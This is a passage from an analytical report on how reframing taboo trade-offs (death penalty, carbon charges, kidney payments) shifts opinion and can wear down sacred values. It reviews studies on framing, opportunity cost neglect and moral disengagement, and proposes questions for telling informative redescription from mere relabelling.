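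Well-known examples of reframing are also a biased sample, because people remember the slogans that worked. To find out how often advocates succeed at reframing an issue, Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007), in *Washington*, took a random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on, ranging from trade with China to payments for cervical smear tests. They interviewed 315 lobbyists and officials, then went back to one person per issue 18 to 24 months later. The frame, meaning the central idea through which people understood the dispute, had changed on only four issues, and on three of those it had changed only in part.

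The study found only one complete change in how an issue was described, in a debate about an old tax on telephone bills. Phone companies wanted to abolish the tax, but the economy weakened and legislators began to think about the $5 billion a year it raised. Skilled lobbying didn't cause the change. However, the study covered a short period, and most of the issues were well advanced when the interviews began, so it doesn't rule out slower changes or a strong effect from the first description of a new issue.

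### Counting frames in the news

Researchers can get closer to cause and effect by counting how often each description appears in the news and comparing the counts with later opinions and decisions. *All Frames Are Not Equal* (De Boef, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of pesticides. From 1900 to 1956, more than 90% of the pesticide articles in an American magazine index were positive in tone, and most dealt with farming and the fight against disease. The positive share fell from 78% to 36% in 1957 alone and averaged about 20% from then until 1990, as writers turned to toxic waste and harm to wildlife. From counts like these, researchers can date a change in the public description and look for what came before it.

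De Boef and colleagues mainly study the death penalty. Americans had long argued about whether execution is morally right, with one side citing the sanctity of life and the other "an eye for an eye". From about 1996, opponents increasingly argued that courts make mistakes and that executions are irreversible. People can accept this innocence frame and still believe that murderers deserve to die. The researchers call it a conflict-displacing frame because it moves the argument to a different question, whereas a conflict-reinforcing frame requires the other side to admit that it was wrong.

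In one experiment, 184 students read an article about the death penalty debate. Researchers changed only the headline, opening and ending, to stress innocence, a moral argument for execution, a moral argument against it, or none of these. The middle of every article mentioned all three arguments. Average support for the death penalty was about the same in each group, but the students gave different kinds of reasons for their opinions. Even supporters of execution were open to the point about innocence, which was hard to rebut with other arguments about innocence. Students offered 66 moral arguments for the death penalty and 77 against it, but only 3 arguments about innocence for it and 45 against it.

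Baumgartner, De Boef and Amber Boydstun followed the frame over time in their 2008 book, *The Decline of the Death Penalty and the Discovery of Innocence*, by coding almost four thousand *New York Times* articles published since 1960. They found that the balance of coverage for and against execution helped predict both public opinion and the number of death sentences, even after they controlled for the murder rate. This is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after story, but it cannot separate the effect of the frame from the effect of the facts behind it, because American courts really were freeing innocent people. States released 119 people from death row between 1973 and 2005. In this report's terms, the innocence frame was an informative redescription, so we can infer little from its success about what a new label could achieve without such facts.

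Clifford, Jerit and colleagues (2015), in *Moral Concerns and Policy Attitudes*, counted moral arguments about stem cell research in *New York Times* articles from September 2007 to December 2010. They matched the counts to 13,332 people who answered an online survey on moral values and politics, by the week each person took part. Support for funding the research rose with arguments in its favour, which had more effect than arguments against it. Caring about suffering was strongly linked to opinions on the issue, but only among people who followed politics and so had probably heard the arguments. The volunteers were unusually liberal and well educated, and most answered in weeks when the newspaper printed few or no such arguments.

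Opponents of embryo research may have weakened their own case by arguing mostly that it harmed developing human life. Many people's first reaction to experiments on embryos was disgust, which is tied to the value of purity. Supporters were also appealing to harm, so the opponents' argument invited a comparison between embryos and patients with Parkinson's disease or spinal injuries, and the patients were easier to picture.

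### When the other side answers

Most of the experiments on moral reframing showed people one message without an opposing one. Berry and colleagues found that in politics, the people who would lose from a new description usually have the money, allies and time to resist it. Policies take years to pass through Congress, so nobody can win with a surprise slogan. Lobbyists knew their opponents' arguments in detail and talked about them at length in interviews. A group in a coalition may also have to negotiate with its partners before changing its message.

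A poll on Medicaid shows how far counterarguments can shift opinion. In 2025 the health research organisation KFF found that 62% of American adults supported work requirements for Medicaid. Support fell to 32% after KFF told supporters that most people on Medicaid already worked and that many risked losing coverage because of paperwork. Support rose when opponents heard that the requirements could reserve Medicaid for groups such as the elderly, disabled people and poor children. An experiment that tested only one of these arguments would have found a shift only in the direction of that argument. Voters who hear both may end up close to their original view.

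Opponents can also make a trade-off sound taboo again, as conservatives did when they replaced the medical name for a late abortion procedure with "partial birth abortion". Berry and colleagues point out that the medical term made the procedure seem like a matter for doctors, while the new one made almost everybody feel entitled to an opinion, and supporters of abortion rights never restored a neutral term. Republicans likewise adopted "death tax" for the estate tax after a party pollster found that the phrase made voters angrier.

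Replacing a description that has already caused offence seems to be harder. When President George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security pension contributions, the public reacted badly to "privatising" the system. The White House began calling the accounts "personal" instead of "private", without changing the plan. By then voters had heard the original term, and the new one never caught on.

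## When does a redescription give a good reason, and when does it only rename the act?

A new description can persuade people whether or not it gives them a good reason to change their minds. Telling informative redescription from relabelling requires a test. Defenders and critics of reframing each have a serious point, and the test must respect both.

### The fact that outrage may leave out

Public budgets are limited, so money that a health service does not spend on one patient can save another. In those cases, "they kept the money" is misleading, and describing the decision as a tragic choice between patients corrects it. Outraged listeners may not have thought about the other patients.

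People often overlook what else money could buy, which psychologists call opportunity cost neglect. The meta-analysis *Opportunity cost neglect* describes a 2009 experiment in which Frederick and co-workers reminded people that they could spend their money on other things. The share willing to buy a product fell from 73% to 37%. The effect on public spending seems smaller. In *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, Persson and Tinghög (2020) asked 957 people, some of them international experts on setting priorities in health care, to act as policymakers. Participants were six to ten percentage points less likely to invest in a public health programme when reminded of other uses for the money.

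Forgetting other patients may not be the whole explanation. The economist Tinghög argues in *The psychology of opportunity costs* that patient safety often outweighs every other consideration, and that decision-makers rarely think openly about other uses of the resources. Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, proposed that health outweighs cost when people choose between treatments, even if the same people have rated the treatments as equally good. If so, reminding people about other patients will change some minds but leave many unchanged.

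### The speaker's choice of facts

Critics of reframing point out that the speaker decides which facts listeners hear. Maya's director, for example, mentioned the newborn unit but not the emergency money she never requested. Critics can also object that listeners may consent only because they haven't seen the original description. Someone who accepts a "contribution" but would refuse a "price" has agreed to a description of the trade, not to the trade itself, and a speaker who knows this is relying on the listener's ignorance.

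Defenders can reply that every description leaves something out, including the blunt one. An opponent who says that officials "put a price on a child's life" has also chosen which facts to mention. Selecting facts therefore can't be a fault in itself. The fault must lie in omitting something that would change the listener's mind, or in using a word to persuade the listener when the facts would not.

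### One charge with two names

Psychologists at Columbia University tested relabelling in experiments on carbon emissions, published in 2010. In the first, 245 Americans chose between identical products at two prices, such as a cross-country flight that cost $345 without a carbon charge and $352 with one. The charge, described to some participants as a tax and to others as an offset, would fund alternative energy or carbon capture. Among Republicans, 53% chose the more expensive product when the charge was called an offset, compared with 13% when it was called a tax.

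The researchers had also given slightly different reasons for the tax and the offset, so the label might not have caused the whole gap. In a second experiment, 337 people chose between two airline tickets, and the researchers changed only the label. The table shows how many chose the more expensive ticket.

| Party | Charge called an offset | Charge called a tax |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 64% | 62% |
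| Independents | 63% | 37% |
| Republicans | 58% | 26% |

Participants in this experiment also wrote down their thoughts before choosing. When the charge was called a tax, Republicans tended to think of reasons for the cheaper ticket earlier than Democrats did, and to list more of them. The researchers believe that the reasons people look for first crowd out later ones. The order and balance of these thoughts accounted for about half of the variation in people's choices. The word "tax" changed what Republicans thought of first without giving them any new information about the ticket.

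In the first experiment, participants read that the charge might or might not be mandatory, and Republicans and independents were more willing to make it mandatory when it was called an offset than when it was called a tax. Taxes are compulsory and offsets usually are not, but that difference does not justify their preference, because a compulsory offset on every ticket is effectively a tax. The result does not show that Democrats reason better. They probably had no strong dislike of the word "tax", and a different word might have influenced them and left Republicans unaffected.

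### Facts about kidneys

The clearest contrast comes from a study that gave people information and barely changed what the act was called. *Sacred Values?* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2015) surveyed 3,417 Americans online about regulated payments to organ donors or their families. Nearly half read about 500 words on the kidney shortage, and the others read either nothing or an unrelated text about flu.

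The researchers measured support for payments indirectly so that people could answer privately. Half of each group saw four unrelated statements and reported only how many applied to them. The other half saw the same four plus a fifth in favour of payments. The difference between the two halves' average counts gives the share of people who agreed with the fifth statement. In the comparison group the averages were 1.98 and 2.51, so about 53% supported payments. Among people who had read about the shortage, 73% did.

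The 20-point gain is large but imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 33 points. Elias and his co-authors write that about 38.5% of initial opponents changed their minds, but they seem to have divided the gain by the share of supporters. Dividing by the share of opponents gives about 43%.

Readers learned that 99,500 Americans were waiting for a kidney in 2013, when surgeons performed only about 16,900 transplants. They read about exchanges between incompatible donor-patient pairs, countries that presume consent to donation after death, and an estimate that paying donors about $15,000 each would raise the number of transplants to roughly 23,000. About 90% of readers found the information reliable.

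People seem to have responded to particular facts about kidneys. Reading alone did not cause the change, because the flu text had no effect. In a companion experiment, a text about the general benefits of market exchange left support for organ payments about the same.

Elias and colleagues then repeated the exercise with new participants and two other forbidden trades. A text on research linking legal indoor prostitution to less sexual violence and disease moved support only from 63% to 67%, and a text suggesting that legal slavery contracts might improve the lives of people already enslaved moved it from 4% to 11%. Neither change was statistically reliable. On prostitution, support rose among men (76% to 92%) and fell among women (53% to 44%). These subgroup figures are rough, but they suggest that the same fact can give some people a reason to accept a trade and others a reason to resist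 it.

### Four questions

The arguments and the two studies suggest four questions to ask of any redescription:

1. Are the added facts true?
2. Is the claimed alternative, such as another use of the money, real?
3. Has the speaker left out anything that would matter to the listener?
4. Does the listener still accept the trade after seeing both descriptions together?

The carbon label falls at the start, since it added no facts to check. The kidney text is a better trial.

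Most of the survey's facts came from the national transplant registry, but the figure of 23,000 transplants was an estimate. Julio Elías, who co-wrote the survey, had developed the method behind it with Gary Becker. Nobody could easily check the estimate, because paying donors was illegal in every country except Iran. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has argued for government-run pilot studies that would show both the benefits and any unintended effects. Until someone runs them, a speaker who wants to use the figure honestly has to call it an estimate, as the researchers did.

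Whether an alternative is real depends on what will happen if the listener agrees. A minister may say that a cut to one service will pay for cancer nurses. If the saving then goes towards the deficit, the reason was false, however badly the hospitals needed nurses. Listeners can check by asking whether the money is set aside for a named purpose and whether somebody will be able to confirm that it was spent that way. "Vital services" is too vague to check. In the kidney text, the alternative was the extra transplants that payments were supposed to produce, so whether it is real depends on the same estimate.

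The kidney text's worst fault is that it did not tell respondents who would pay the donors. Four years later, in *Paying for Kidneys?*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019) tested whether this affects support. They described the kidney shortage to 2,666 Americans and then showed each of them one of eight ways of paying donors. These varied in whether the payment was cash or a benefit such as a tax credit or tuition voucher, whether it was worth $30,000 or $100,000, and whether a public agency or the patient paid. Support was about 15 points lower when the patient paid, mainly because respondents thought it unfair to patients. The size and form of the payment made no difference.

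This result suggests that researchers can settle arguments about whether an omission is material by telling some people the missing fact and seeing whether their verdict changes. By that standard, leaving out who would pay was a serious omission in 2015, but leaving out the exact form of payment was not. Readers might have been much less impressed by the extra transplants if they had known that patients would pay.

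In the 2019 survey, acceptance of the trade did not depend on overlooking the moral objections. The researchers asked half of the respondents to judge each system for exploitation, undue influence, fairness and human dignity while choosing. Opponents describe the trade in these terms, yet support was about the same as among respondents who were not asked to make these judgments.

### When listeners hear both descriptions

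In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, the political scientist James Druckman (2001) asks whether people who respond to framing are incompetent as citizens, and separates two effects that researchers often lump together. An equivalency effect occurs when logically equivalent descriptions lead people to different choices. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, 72% chose a programme certain to save 200 of 600 people, but only 22% chose it when told instead that 400 would die. An emphasis effect occurs when a speaker stresses one relevant consideration over another, such as free speech rather than public safety when discussing a Ku Klux Klan rally.

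Druckman thinks only equivalency effects show that people are basing a preference on arbitrary information. Someone who opposes the rally after thinking about safety has given weight to a real consideration. Druckman also found that people do not follow every emphasis. In one of his experiments, 70 people read an article about the rally. When the article was attributed to *The New York Times*, readers were more tolerant of the rally if it stressed free speech than if it stressed safety (4.22 against 2.56 on a 7-point scale). When the same articles were attributed to *The National Enquirer*, the emphasis made no difference. The groups were small, but the pattern is consistent with people judging whether to trust a source before adopting its view of what matters.

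Druckman also reports a national survey in which Sniderman and Theriault (1999) gave some participants the violence argument about an extremist rally, some the free speech argument, and others both. Either argument alone pulled people towards it. When people received both, the effect disappeared and they followed their own general principles, so those who valued freedom over order supported the rally. Druckman points out that in politics people may seldom hear both sides equally, which is a reason to present them together deliberately.

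Nobody seems to have shown people both names for the carbon charge at once. If someone did, some Republicans might decide that they had been unfair to the tax, and others that they had been misled by the word "offset". Both groups would then judge the charge the same way under either name, so the comparison would show that the label had affected their judgments, but not which verdict was right.

### A comparison can tilt the answer

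Comparing two options side by side can affect how people judge them. Bartels (2008), in *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, asked 48 students to judge officials who faced seven choices. In one, 600 children will die of a disease unless an official vaccinates them, but the vaccine will kill 480. One official refuses to harm any child, and all 600 die. Another compares the death tolls and vaccinates.

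Students first judged these decisions one at a time. When they held a protected value on the topic, they approved less of the official who acted (4.30 on an 8-point scale, compared with 5.39 when they did not). Their approval of doing nothing was about the same either way. The gap was widest among students who said they relied on intuition.

About two months later, 32 of the students returned and saw both decisions for each problem together. They approved of acting more than of doing nothing in all seven problems, whether or not they held a protected value. Those with protected values even judged the official who did nothing slightly more harshly than the others did (3.55 against 3.96).

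The comparison made the numbers easier to weigh but gave the students no new facts, because they had already read that every child would die without the vaccine. Bartels notes that philosophers disagree about how to treat an intuition that weakens in such a comparison. Some utilitarians, who judge acts by the total good they do, would discard it. Deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they produce the best results, would count the original reaction as evidence. Displaying 480 deaths beside 600 therefore favours the utilitarian side.

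The sample was small, and the students compared two decisions, whereas the last of the four questions involves comparing two descriptions of one decision. But the warning still applies. A fair comparison has to include opponents' objections to the act, in their own words, as well as a table of outcomes.

### Deciding together or pricing openly

Fiske and Tetlock propose a procedure called pluralizing for groups that have to make taboo trade-offs. The group first accepts anger and confusion as natural reactions, not errors to correct. Its members agree to work as a community with a shared problem, and each gives examples of using all four types of relationship in their own life. Each member then has to defend at least one solution of every type.

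A communal solution to an organ shortage would appeal to common humanity, and one based on authority would require donation by law. Equality matching would bar people who refuse to donate from receiving an organ, and market pricing would let people buy and sell organs. Finally, group members publicly acknowledge that each kind of practice is legitimate in some part of life, and raise difficulties as questions they need help with. The group might decide to allow sales with protection for the poor, or to ban sales and allow awards for community spirit.

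This procedure makes it hard for a single speaker to control the description, because every member has to argue from several descriptions. It also builds in the last of the four questions. Fiske and Tetlock answer sceptics who call it cumbersome by saying that ordinary politics lets demagogues prevail and that cost-benefit analysis overrides distinctions people value for their own sake. But they do not report trying the procedure, so they can only hope it works better than a normal committee.

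Economists instead put every consideration on a common scale, usually money. An economist can argue that this is more honest, because any limited budget already implies prices. Suppose a service pays $100,000 to save a life on the roads and refuses to pay $1 million to save one in hospital. It has set a price for both, whether or not it admits this. If it publishes the figures, citizens can ask why one life received less than the other and check that the answer is the same next year. A committee that speaks only of shared values can hide an inconsistency for decades. Fiske and Tetlock concede that people limit what they spend on their own safety, and spend less on other people's.

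The economist is right about amounts. Opponents can check a published figure, and it is a better answer to the question about alternatives than a speech is. But a common scale doesn't settle what belongs on it. If the 2019 survey had recorded only the number of transplants, it would have missed the respondents' objection to patients paying, which depended on who paid and not on how many people lived. A deliberating group could use the economist's figures and list beside them the objections they leave out. Neither side would get everything it wants, since Fiske and Tetlock doubt that people can reliably compare across types of relationship.

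### Cases the questions leave open

Some redescriptions add no fact and still give a good reason. Druckman describes an old survey in which 36% of Americans said the United States should admit Communist newspaper reporters. The figure rose to 73% when people were first asked whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. The earlier question gave them no new information, but it reminded them of a principle of fair treatment. By a strict definition this is closer to relabelling than to informing, yet most people would think the reminder was fair. The test is whether listeners, shown what happened, would be glad of the reminder or feel tricked.

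Changes in who is billed are also hard to classify. The Environmental Defense Fund's *New social science research finds people are willing to put a price* describes a study that varied both the name of a carbon charge and whether fossil fuel companies or consumers were billed. The organisation says acceptance depended on both. Who is billed is a fact, so mentioning it looks informative. But if the companies raise their prices by the amount of the charge, consumers pay either way, and mentioning who is billed has misled them about what they cared about.

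The award for community spirit is similar. If a state gives every kidney donor a medal and $30,000, a critic can fairly call the award a payment under another name. A defender can reply that the patient no longer pays and that nobody haggles over the sum. The 2019 results suggest that the public would care more about who pays than about the medal, so the defender should start with the change of payer and admit that the money is the same.

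Answering these questions also does not settle whether to accept the trade. About 46% of the 2019 respondents favoured paying donors and 21% opposed it, regardless of how many extra transplants resulted. Only about 18% moved from opposition to support as the number of transplants rose, and for them an accurate figure could decide the matter. Someone in the 21% could agree that the figure was right, that nothing was missing and that both descriptions were fair, and still oppose payment without having misunderstood anything.

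## How can a firm commitment wear away when nobody argues against it?

A person can sincerely believe that nobody should trade a life for money and still accept more and more decisions that do so, if she stops recognising them as such trades. She has to decide whether her rule covers a case before she can judge the case by it. Reframing changes that decision, so she keeps the rule but applies it to fewer cases.

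Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose a citizens' panel reviews 1,000 health care spending decisions. It refuses 90% of the cases it sees as taboo and 30% of those it sees as tragic. At first it sees 95% of the cases as taboo, but after officials learn to describe their decisions differently, it sees only 40% of similar cases that way. The last row of the table shows another way to reach the same total.

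| Invented panel | Refusals among cases seen as taboo | Refusals among cases seen as tragic | Total refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 855 of 950 (90%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 870 (87%) |
| After new descriptions | 360 of 400 (90%) | 180 of 600 (30%) | 540 (54%) |
| After a weakening of the rule itself | 525 of 950 (about 55%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 540 (54%) |

Someone who counted only refusals could not tell the second row from the third. Asking the panel whether it is ever right to trade a life for money would reveal the weaker rule but not the effect of the new descriptions. The figures assume that the panel treats a case it once saw as taboo and now sees as tragic like any other tragic case. If members stayed uneasy about such cases, refusals would fall by less.

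Such a fall may be a correction. If 550 of the decisions really did set one patient's life against another's, the panel had been misapplying its rule and now applies it properly. The commitment has worn away only if the panel also approves cases in which nobody else's life was at stake.

### How lasting are the rules themselves?

If a sacred value works as a ready-made rule, as Sloman argues, people should apply it quickly. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* (Hamid, Pretus and colleagues, 2019) reports signs of this among 30 men in and around Barcelona who supported Lashkar-et-Taiba, the militant Islamist group behind the 2008 Mumbai attacks. The researchers counted a value as sacred if a man refused any material incentive to give it up and held to it whatever other people thought. In a brain scanner, the men rated how willing they were to fight and die for each of twelve values,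 such as the belief that nobody should caricature the Prophet Muhammad.

The men answered faster about sacred values (4.72 seconds on average, compared with 5.49 for other values), and brain regions that earlier studies had linked to weighing costs and benefits were less active. These regions do many other things, so the scans are weaker evidence than the answers, but both fit the idea that the men were applying a rule they already had.

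Sacred values also last. Six months later the researchers reached 18 of the men, who still classed almost all the same values as sacred. In *The price of your soul*, participants could auction off their answers to questions about personal values, and a follow-up 6 to 14 months later found that 96.4% of their sacred values had stayed the same. Values that people had been willing to sell were less stable. If commitments this durable give way in practice, the cause may well be how people classify cases.

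### Judging one act in two ways

For the middle step to matter, people must be able to see the same act as a moral question or as something else, and their verdicts must depend on which view they take. Van Bavel, Packer and colleagues (2012), in *The Importance of Moral Construal*, tested this with a long list of actions, from murder and shoplifting to riding a bike. They had students rate some actions by how morally good or bad they were and others by how good or bad they would be for the student personally. After each rating, the students said how many other people should do the same or, in later experiments, whether everyone should be forbidden or required to do it.

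In their third experiment, 145 students rated the same actions both morally and non-morally, switching every few seconds. The students' moral ratings were faster and more closely predicted their views about what everyone should do (a standardised coefficient of 0.72 against 0.58). Students tended to conclude that nobody should be allowed to do something they had called morally bad, and they drew that conclusion less consistently about actions they had called unpleasant or bad for themselves.

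These differences are modest. Moral ratings were typically about a tenth of a point further from the average on a 7-point scale, and the average rating was the same either way. The researchers told participants which question to answer, so nobody redescribed anything. Their results concern how quickly and how closely the second judgement followed the first. They do not show that a student who had just thought about her own advantage was more willing to permit shoplifting. Van Bavel and colleagues expect the least flexibility for acts that people already condemn strongly, such as smothering a baby, and sacred values usually cover such acts.

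The experiments support a distinction that business ethics researchers draw between moral awareness and moral judgement. A manager may do something wrong because she judged it acceptable, or because she never saw it as a moral matter. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that gave people a cue about which kind of matter they faced. One set of instructions stressed that "to err is human", and another mentioned unethical behaviour and a moral context. Neither set argued for or against any choice. When the decision lay in the distant future, people leaned towards unethical choices after the first set and away from them after the second. The effect depended on how far off the decision was, so such cues may not work in every situation.

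### What people notice

In *Attending to Moral Values*, Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues use attention to explain why sacred values are flexible. People cannot take in everything about a situation, so they judge by whatever stands out. To test whether a strong value changes what people notice, the researchers first showed participants words in coloured type and asked them to name the colour. People who cared a great deal about abortion were slower when the word was "fetus" or "trimester" than when it was "river" or "boat", while people who cared little showed no such delay. Supporters and opponents of abortion rights slowed down equally, so the effect came from how much they cared, not which side they took.

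A strong value should help people recognise when it applies, as long as something in the description brings it to mind. When a hospital writes "this intervention" instead of a child's name, it removes the word that would have caught their attention.

Earlier work suggested that people with protected values ignore quantity, so that destroying one species seems as bad as destroying a hundred. Sachdeva and Medin then varied what stood out by using two logically equivalent questions. One was whether it is less wrong for a harm to happen once than twice, and the other was whether it is worse for it to happen twice than once. The table shows how often people said that the amount mattered.

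| | "Less wrong" question | "Worse" question |
|---|---|---|
| People with a protected value | 38% | 84% |
| People without one | 48% | 74% |

The wording shifted people with protected values, whose commitment was firmer, by 46 percentage points and the others by 26. Iliev and colleagues think people with protected values care intensely about both the act and its results, and respond strongly to whichever the question emphasizes. This may explain why Tanner and Medin found that such people did not respond to the usual change in wording between lives saved and lives lost. That change affects how an outcome sounds, but does not shift attention from the act to the outcome.

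Bartels and Medin asked people whether they would open a dam to save 20 species of fish if doing so would kill some other species. When the first question was only whether to open it, people with protected values were more reluctant than others to accept harm. When Bartels and Medin skipped that question and asked in turn whether to open the dam if 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 species would die, people with protected values were more willing than others to open it. Baron and Ritov could not reproduce this result online, and Iliev and colleagues do not know why.

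One experiment counts against the idea that a rule reliably settles a case. Participants chose between charity programmes that each served two causes. The researchers then added a third programme that was slightly worse for both causes than one of the others, which should not have affected anybody's choice, but it drew people towards the programme it resembled. The researchers had expected people who held a protected value about only one of the causes to resist this, because that cause should have decided their choice, but they were just as susceptible as everyone else.

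Most of these participants were students, although the researchers found that the "less" and "more" wording also affected a sample of Palestinians who endorsed jihadist violence. They warn that in ordinary life, unlike in an interview, people hear competing descriptions and talk them over. A student and a Greenpeace activist may behave very differently even if both call logging unacceptable whatever the benefits.

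### Does one exception lead to another?

Redescribing a single case does little to weaken a commitment. The invented panel changed its behaviour because it came to see hundreds of cases differently, and people might drift in the same way if each exception made the next one look ordinary. In a related experiment reported by Iliev and colleagues, participants read dilemmas in which somebody does harm to prevent a greater harm. In one, a hostage can save himself and several others by killing one of the group. Some versions were gruesome, some were plain, and in some the harm would save far more people.

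In one experiment, participants who first judged gruesome versions of moral dilemmas were then more willing to approve of harm in the plain versions, which must have seemed mild by comparison. Defenders of firm rules fear this kind of slide. But participants who began with the versions that saved the most people were then less willing to approve of harm in the plain versions, where it saved fewer. An official who has just approved a painful trade that saved thousands may therefore be more critical of one that saves only five. Whether one exception leads to more seems to depend on which cases come first, though the experiment followed people through only nine dilemmas.

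### Keeping one's standards while doing harm

The participants in these studies were judging hypothetical choices. Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, wanted to explain how people can do serious harm themselves without giving up their moral standards. His answer, in Bandura (1999), *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, is that people normally hold back from wrongdoing because they would condemn themselves for it, but that this self-condemnation has to be activated. He calls the ways of keeping it switched off moral disengagement. Some of them work by hiding who is responsible or by blaming the victim. Another three change how people see the act itself:

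- **Moral justification** presents harm as service to a worthy purpose. Bandura's main example is military training, which in his account turns ordinary people into fighters without altering their personalities or moral standards. What changes is their view of killing in war, which they come to see as protecting their country or resisting oppressors.
- **Euphemistic labelling** gives the act a harmless name. Bombing becomes "servicing the target", and dead civilians become "collateral damage". Bandura cites a 1975 experiment by Diener and co-workers, who found that people behaved much more cruelly when the researchers used sanitised terms for assault than when they called it aggression.
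- **Advantageous comparison** sets the act beside something worse. Bandura describes a study by Gilovich in which people judged how the United States should respond to a totalitarian threat against a small country. They favoured stronger intervention when the crisis resembled the appeasement of Nazi Germany at Munich than when it resembled Vietnam.

Moral justification resembles presenting a taboo trade-off as service to another sacred value, and euphemism resembles calling the trade-off routine. Bandura gives an example that does both, a US senator's statement that "capital punishment is our society's recognition of the sanctity of human life."

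The theory fits the three steps well because it explains how people with the same standards can behave differently when they classify their conduct differently. The example of the soldier is weaker evidence than it seems. Bandura describes training in general terms and gives no measurements of what recruits believed before and after it, so their standards may have changed too. It is also hard to say when a justification counts as disengagement. Bandura notes that thinkers developed just war principles to specify when force is permissible, and a soldier who fights under those principles may be reasoning correctly. The theory alone cannot distinguish him from a soldier who has deceived himself, because that requires examining their reasons.

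Bandura also suggests how reclassifying harmful work could weaken the rule against it. People who begin by making an exception may come to admire it, because once they see the work as serving a high purpose, they approve of themselves for doing it, try to become good at it and take pride in the results.

### When the value itself loses weight

Ruttan and Nordgren (2021), in *Instrumental Use Erodes Sacred Values*, found evidence that a value can weaken directly. They were interested in companies that promote causes such as diversity or environmental protection to increase profits or improve their reputations. Across seven studies with 2,785 participants, people who saw somebody use a sacred value out of self-interest later considered that value less sacred. In two of the studies, these participants were less willing to donate to related causes, and in another they were less resistant to trading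 the value away.

*Instrumental use erodes sacred values* (Ruttan, 2021), a short post for the Common Cause Foundation, describes studies in which a value lost support without anyone attacking it. In one, people saw a "Happy Earth Day" message on Twitter from NASCAR, the stock car racing organisation. Afterwards they had less respect for Earth Day than people who saw a similar message from a conservation group. In another, participants who read a fictional report that many organisations were launching environmental campaigns for profit became less likely to donate to an environmental cause.

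Ruttan and Nordgren think people learn from such examples how others normally treat a value. If everyone uses diversity as a selling point, it starts to look like something to weigh against other selling points. In Ethical Systems' *The Psychological Cost of Companies Sounding Ethical for Money*, Ruttan says the effect might disappear if companies showed real commitment, and praises the clothing company Patagonia for telling customers not to buy its jackets. She also admits that she shows her business students a slide on the financial returns to social responsibility, and does not feel great about it.

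The kind of communal justification that made a drug company's price rise more acceptable seems to work best when listeners do not think about the company's motives. Ruttan's participants did see the self-interested motive, and they held the value less firmly afterwards. A company that talks about the community may therefore win acceptance from listeners who miss its self-interest, but slightly weaken the commitment to community among those who notice it. Nobody appears to have tested both effects in one experiment.

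Talking about money can also weaken moral conviction. Kodapanakkal and colleagues found this with nonmoral messages that described crime-surveillance technology or hiring algorithms as costly and inefficient, without disputing anybody's moral beliefs. The drop in conviction was only marginally significant in the first study. But in the first two studies, the researchers had measured the same people's convictions a week earlier, which makes it easier to see that the messages caused the change.

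Kodapanakkal and colleagues measured the outcome straight after the message, however, and few people hold sacred values about hiring software. Firmer attitudes may be harder to move in this way. *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* found that moral appeals persuaded people better than nonmoral ones when their attitudes already had a strong moral basis, and worse when they did not. Kodapanakkal and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Van Zant and Moore, who compared very short moral, ambiguous and pragmatic descriptions and found no difference in how moral people's attitudes became. A single relabelled announcement may change how people judge one decision without changing the value itself.

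### What other people are willing to do

The 30 men in Barcelona also took part in a second experiment. The researchers reminded each man of his ratings, then showed him made-up averages that they said came from the city's Pakistani community, to which he belonged. For some values the averages agreed with his ratings, and for others they showed the community as less willing to fight and die, by two points on the 7-point scale. Immediately afterwards, the men rated each value again.

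The men's own willingness fell when their peers had seemed less willing (F(1,29) = 8.03, p = .008). The researchers found no sign that it fell less for sacred values than for the others (interaction with sacredness, p = .67), but with only 30 participants they could easily have missed a moderate difference. They had also planned to show some men a more militant community, but most ratings for sacred values were already too close to the maximum to go higher.

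The men were given false information about what people like them were prepared to do. Nobody gave them a reason to change their minds or redescribed anything, so this is social influence and not reframing. It does show that a person can keep a commitment and do less about it. Hamid and colleagues compare this with research on former extremists, who seldom abandon their beliefs but often lose the motivation to fight for them. The men's values were still sacred to them six months later, but the follow-up did not measure their willingness to fight and die again, so nobody knows whether the lower willingness lasted.

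Social pressure can also strengthen a commitment without any argument. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* reports an experiment in which researchers made some participants feel socially excluded. The excluded participants became more willing than the others to fight and die for values that had not been sacred to them.

### Does outrage protect the value?

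Tetlock's theory suggests that threats should often strengthen a commitment, because outrage and moral cleansing reaffirm the value. Ruttan told Ethical Systems that when she began her research, the existing literature would, if anything, have predicted that people would defend a sacred value used for an unworthy purpose. In her own experience, though, such uses were "cheapening" how she thought about things she cared about.

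Ruttan and Nordgren reconcile the two by pointing to outrage. Using a value for profit provoked less of it than an open taboo trade-off did, so people had less impulse to defend the value. By the same reasoning, successfully reframing a trade as tragic or routine also prevents the anger that would have led people to reaffirm the value. On this view, blunt offers may harden a commitment, as when Palestinian and Israeli absolutists grew angrier at improved deals, while tactful ones leave it undefended. An opponent who insists on the blunt description would then help preserve the value, even if that description were unfair.

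The evidence for protection also has gaps. Students were more willing to campaign against a market in adoption rights after reading a list of taboo trades, but they answered in the same session, so the list may have restored their commitment only briefly. People can also yield while outraged. The men in Barcelona reported much more outrage at their peers' lower ratings when the value was sacred, yet they still moved towards those ratings, and the size of the shift did not depend on how outraged they were.

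It is also unclear how much an exception matters to the person who makes it. Iliev and colleagues mention students who said they would not sell their wedding rings even for far more than the market price. The researchers imagine that the students would sell to pay for a spouse's kidney transplant, and do not think this would undermine what the ring means. They compare sacred values to air, which people rarely think about and cannot do without. Someone who sells a ring to save her husband has honoured the marriage, but a study that only counted refusals would miss this.

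### A study that could decide

In most experiments on reframing, participants make a single judgement straight after reading a description. The results show that people accept a case, but they cannot show whether the value has changed a month later or whether people have begun to classify other cases differently.

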